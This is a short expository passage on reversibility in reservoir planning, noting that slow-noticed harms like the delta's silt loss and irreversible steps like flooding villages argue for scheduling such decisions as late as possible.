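The method for reversing a step has to work in bad conditions, and somebody has to notice the harm while the step can still be reversed. The operators can abandon a release rule within a day, but if they notice the delta's loss of silt only after decades, much of the damage will already be done. Some steps can't be reversed. Once the reservoir fills, draining it won't restore the villages or bring home the families who have built new lives elsewhere. The officials can ask the planner to schedule such steps as late as possible,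 so that they learn more before deciding on them.
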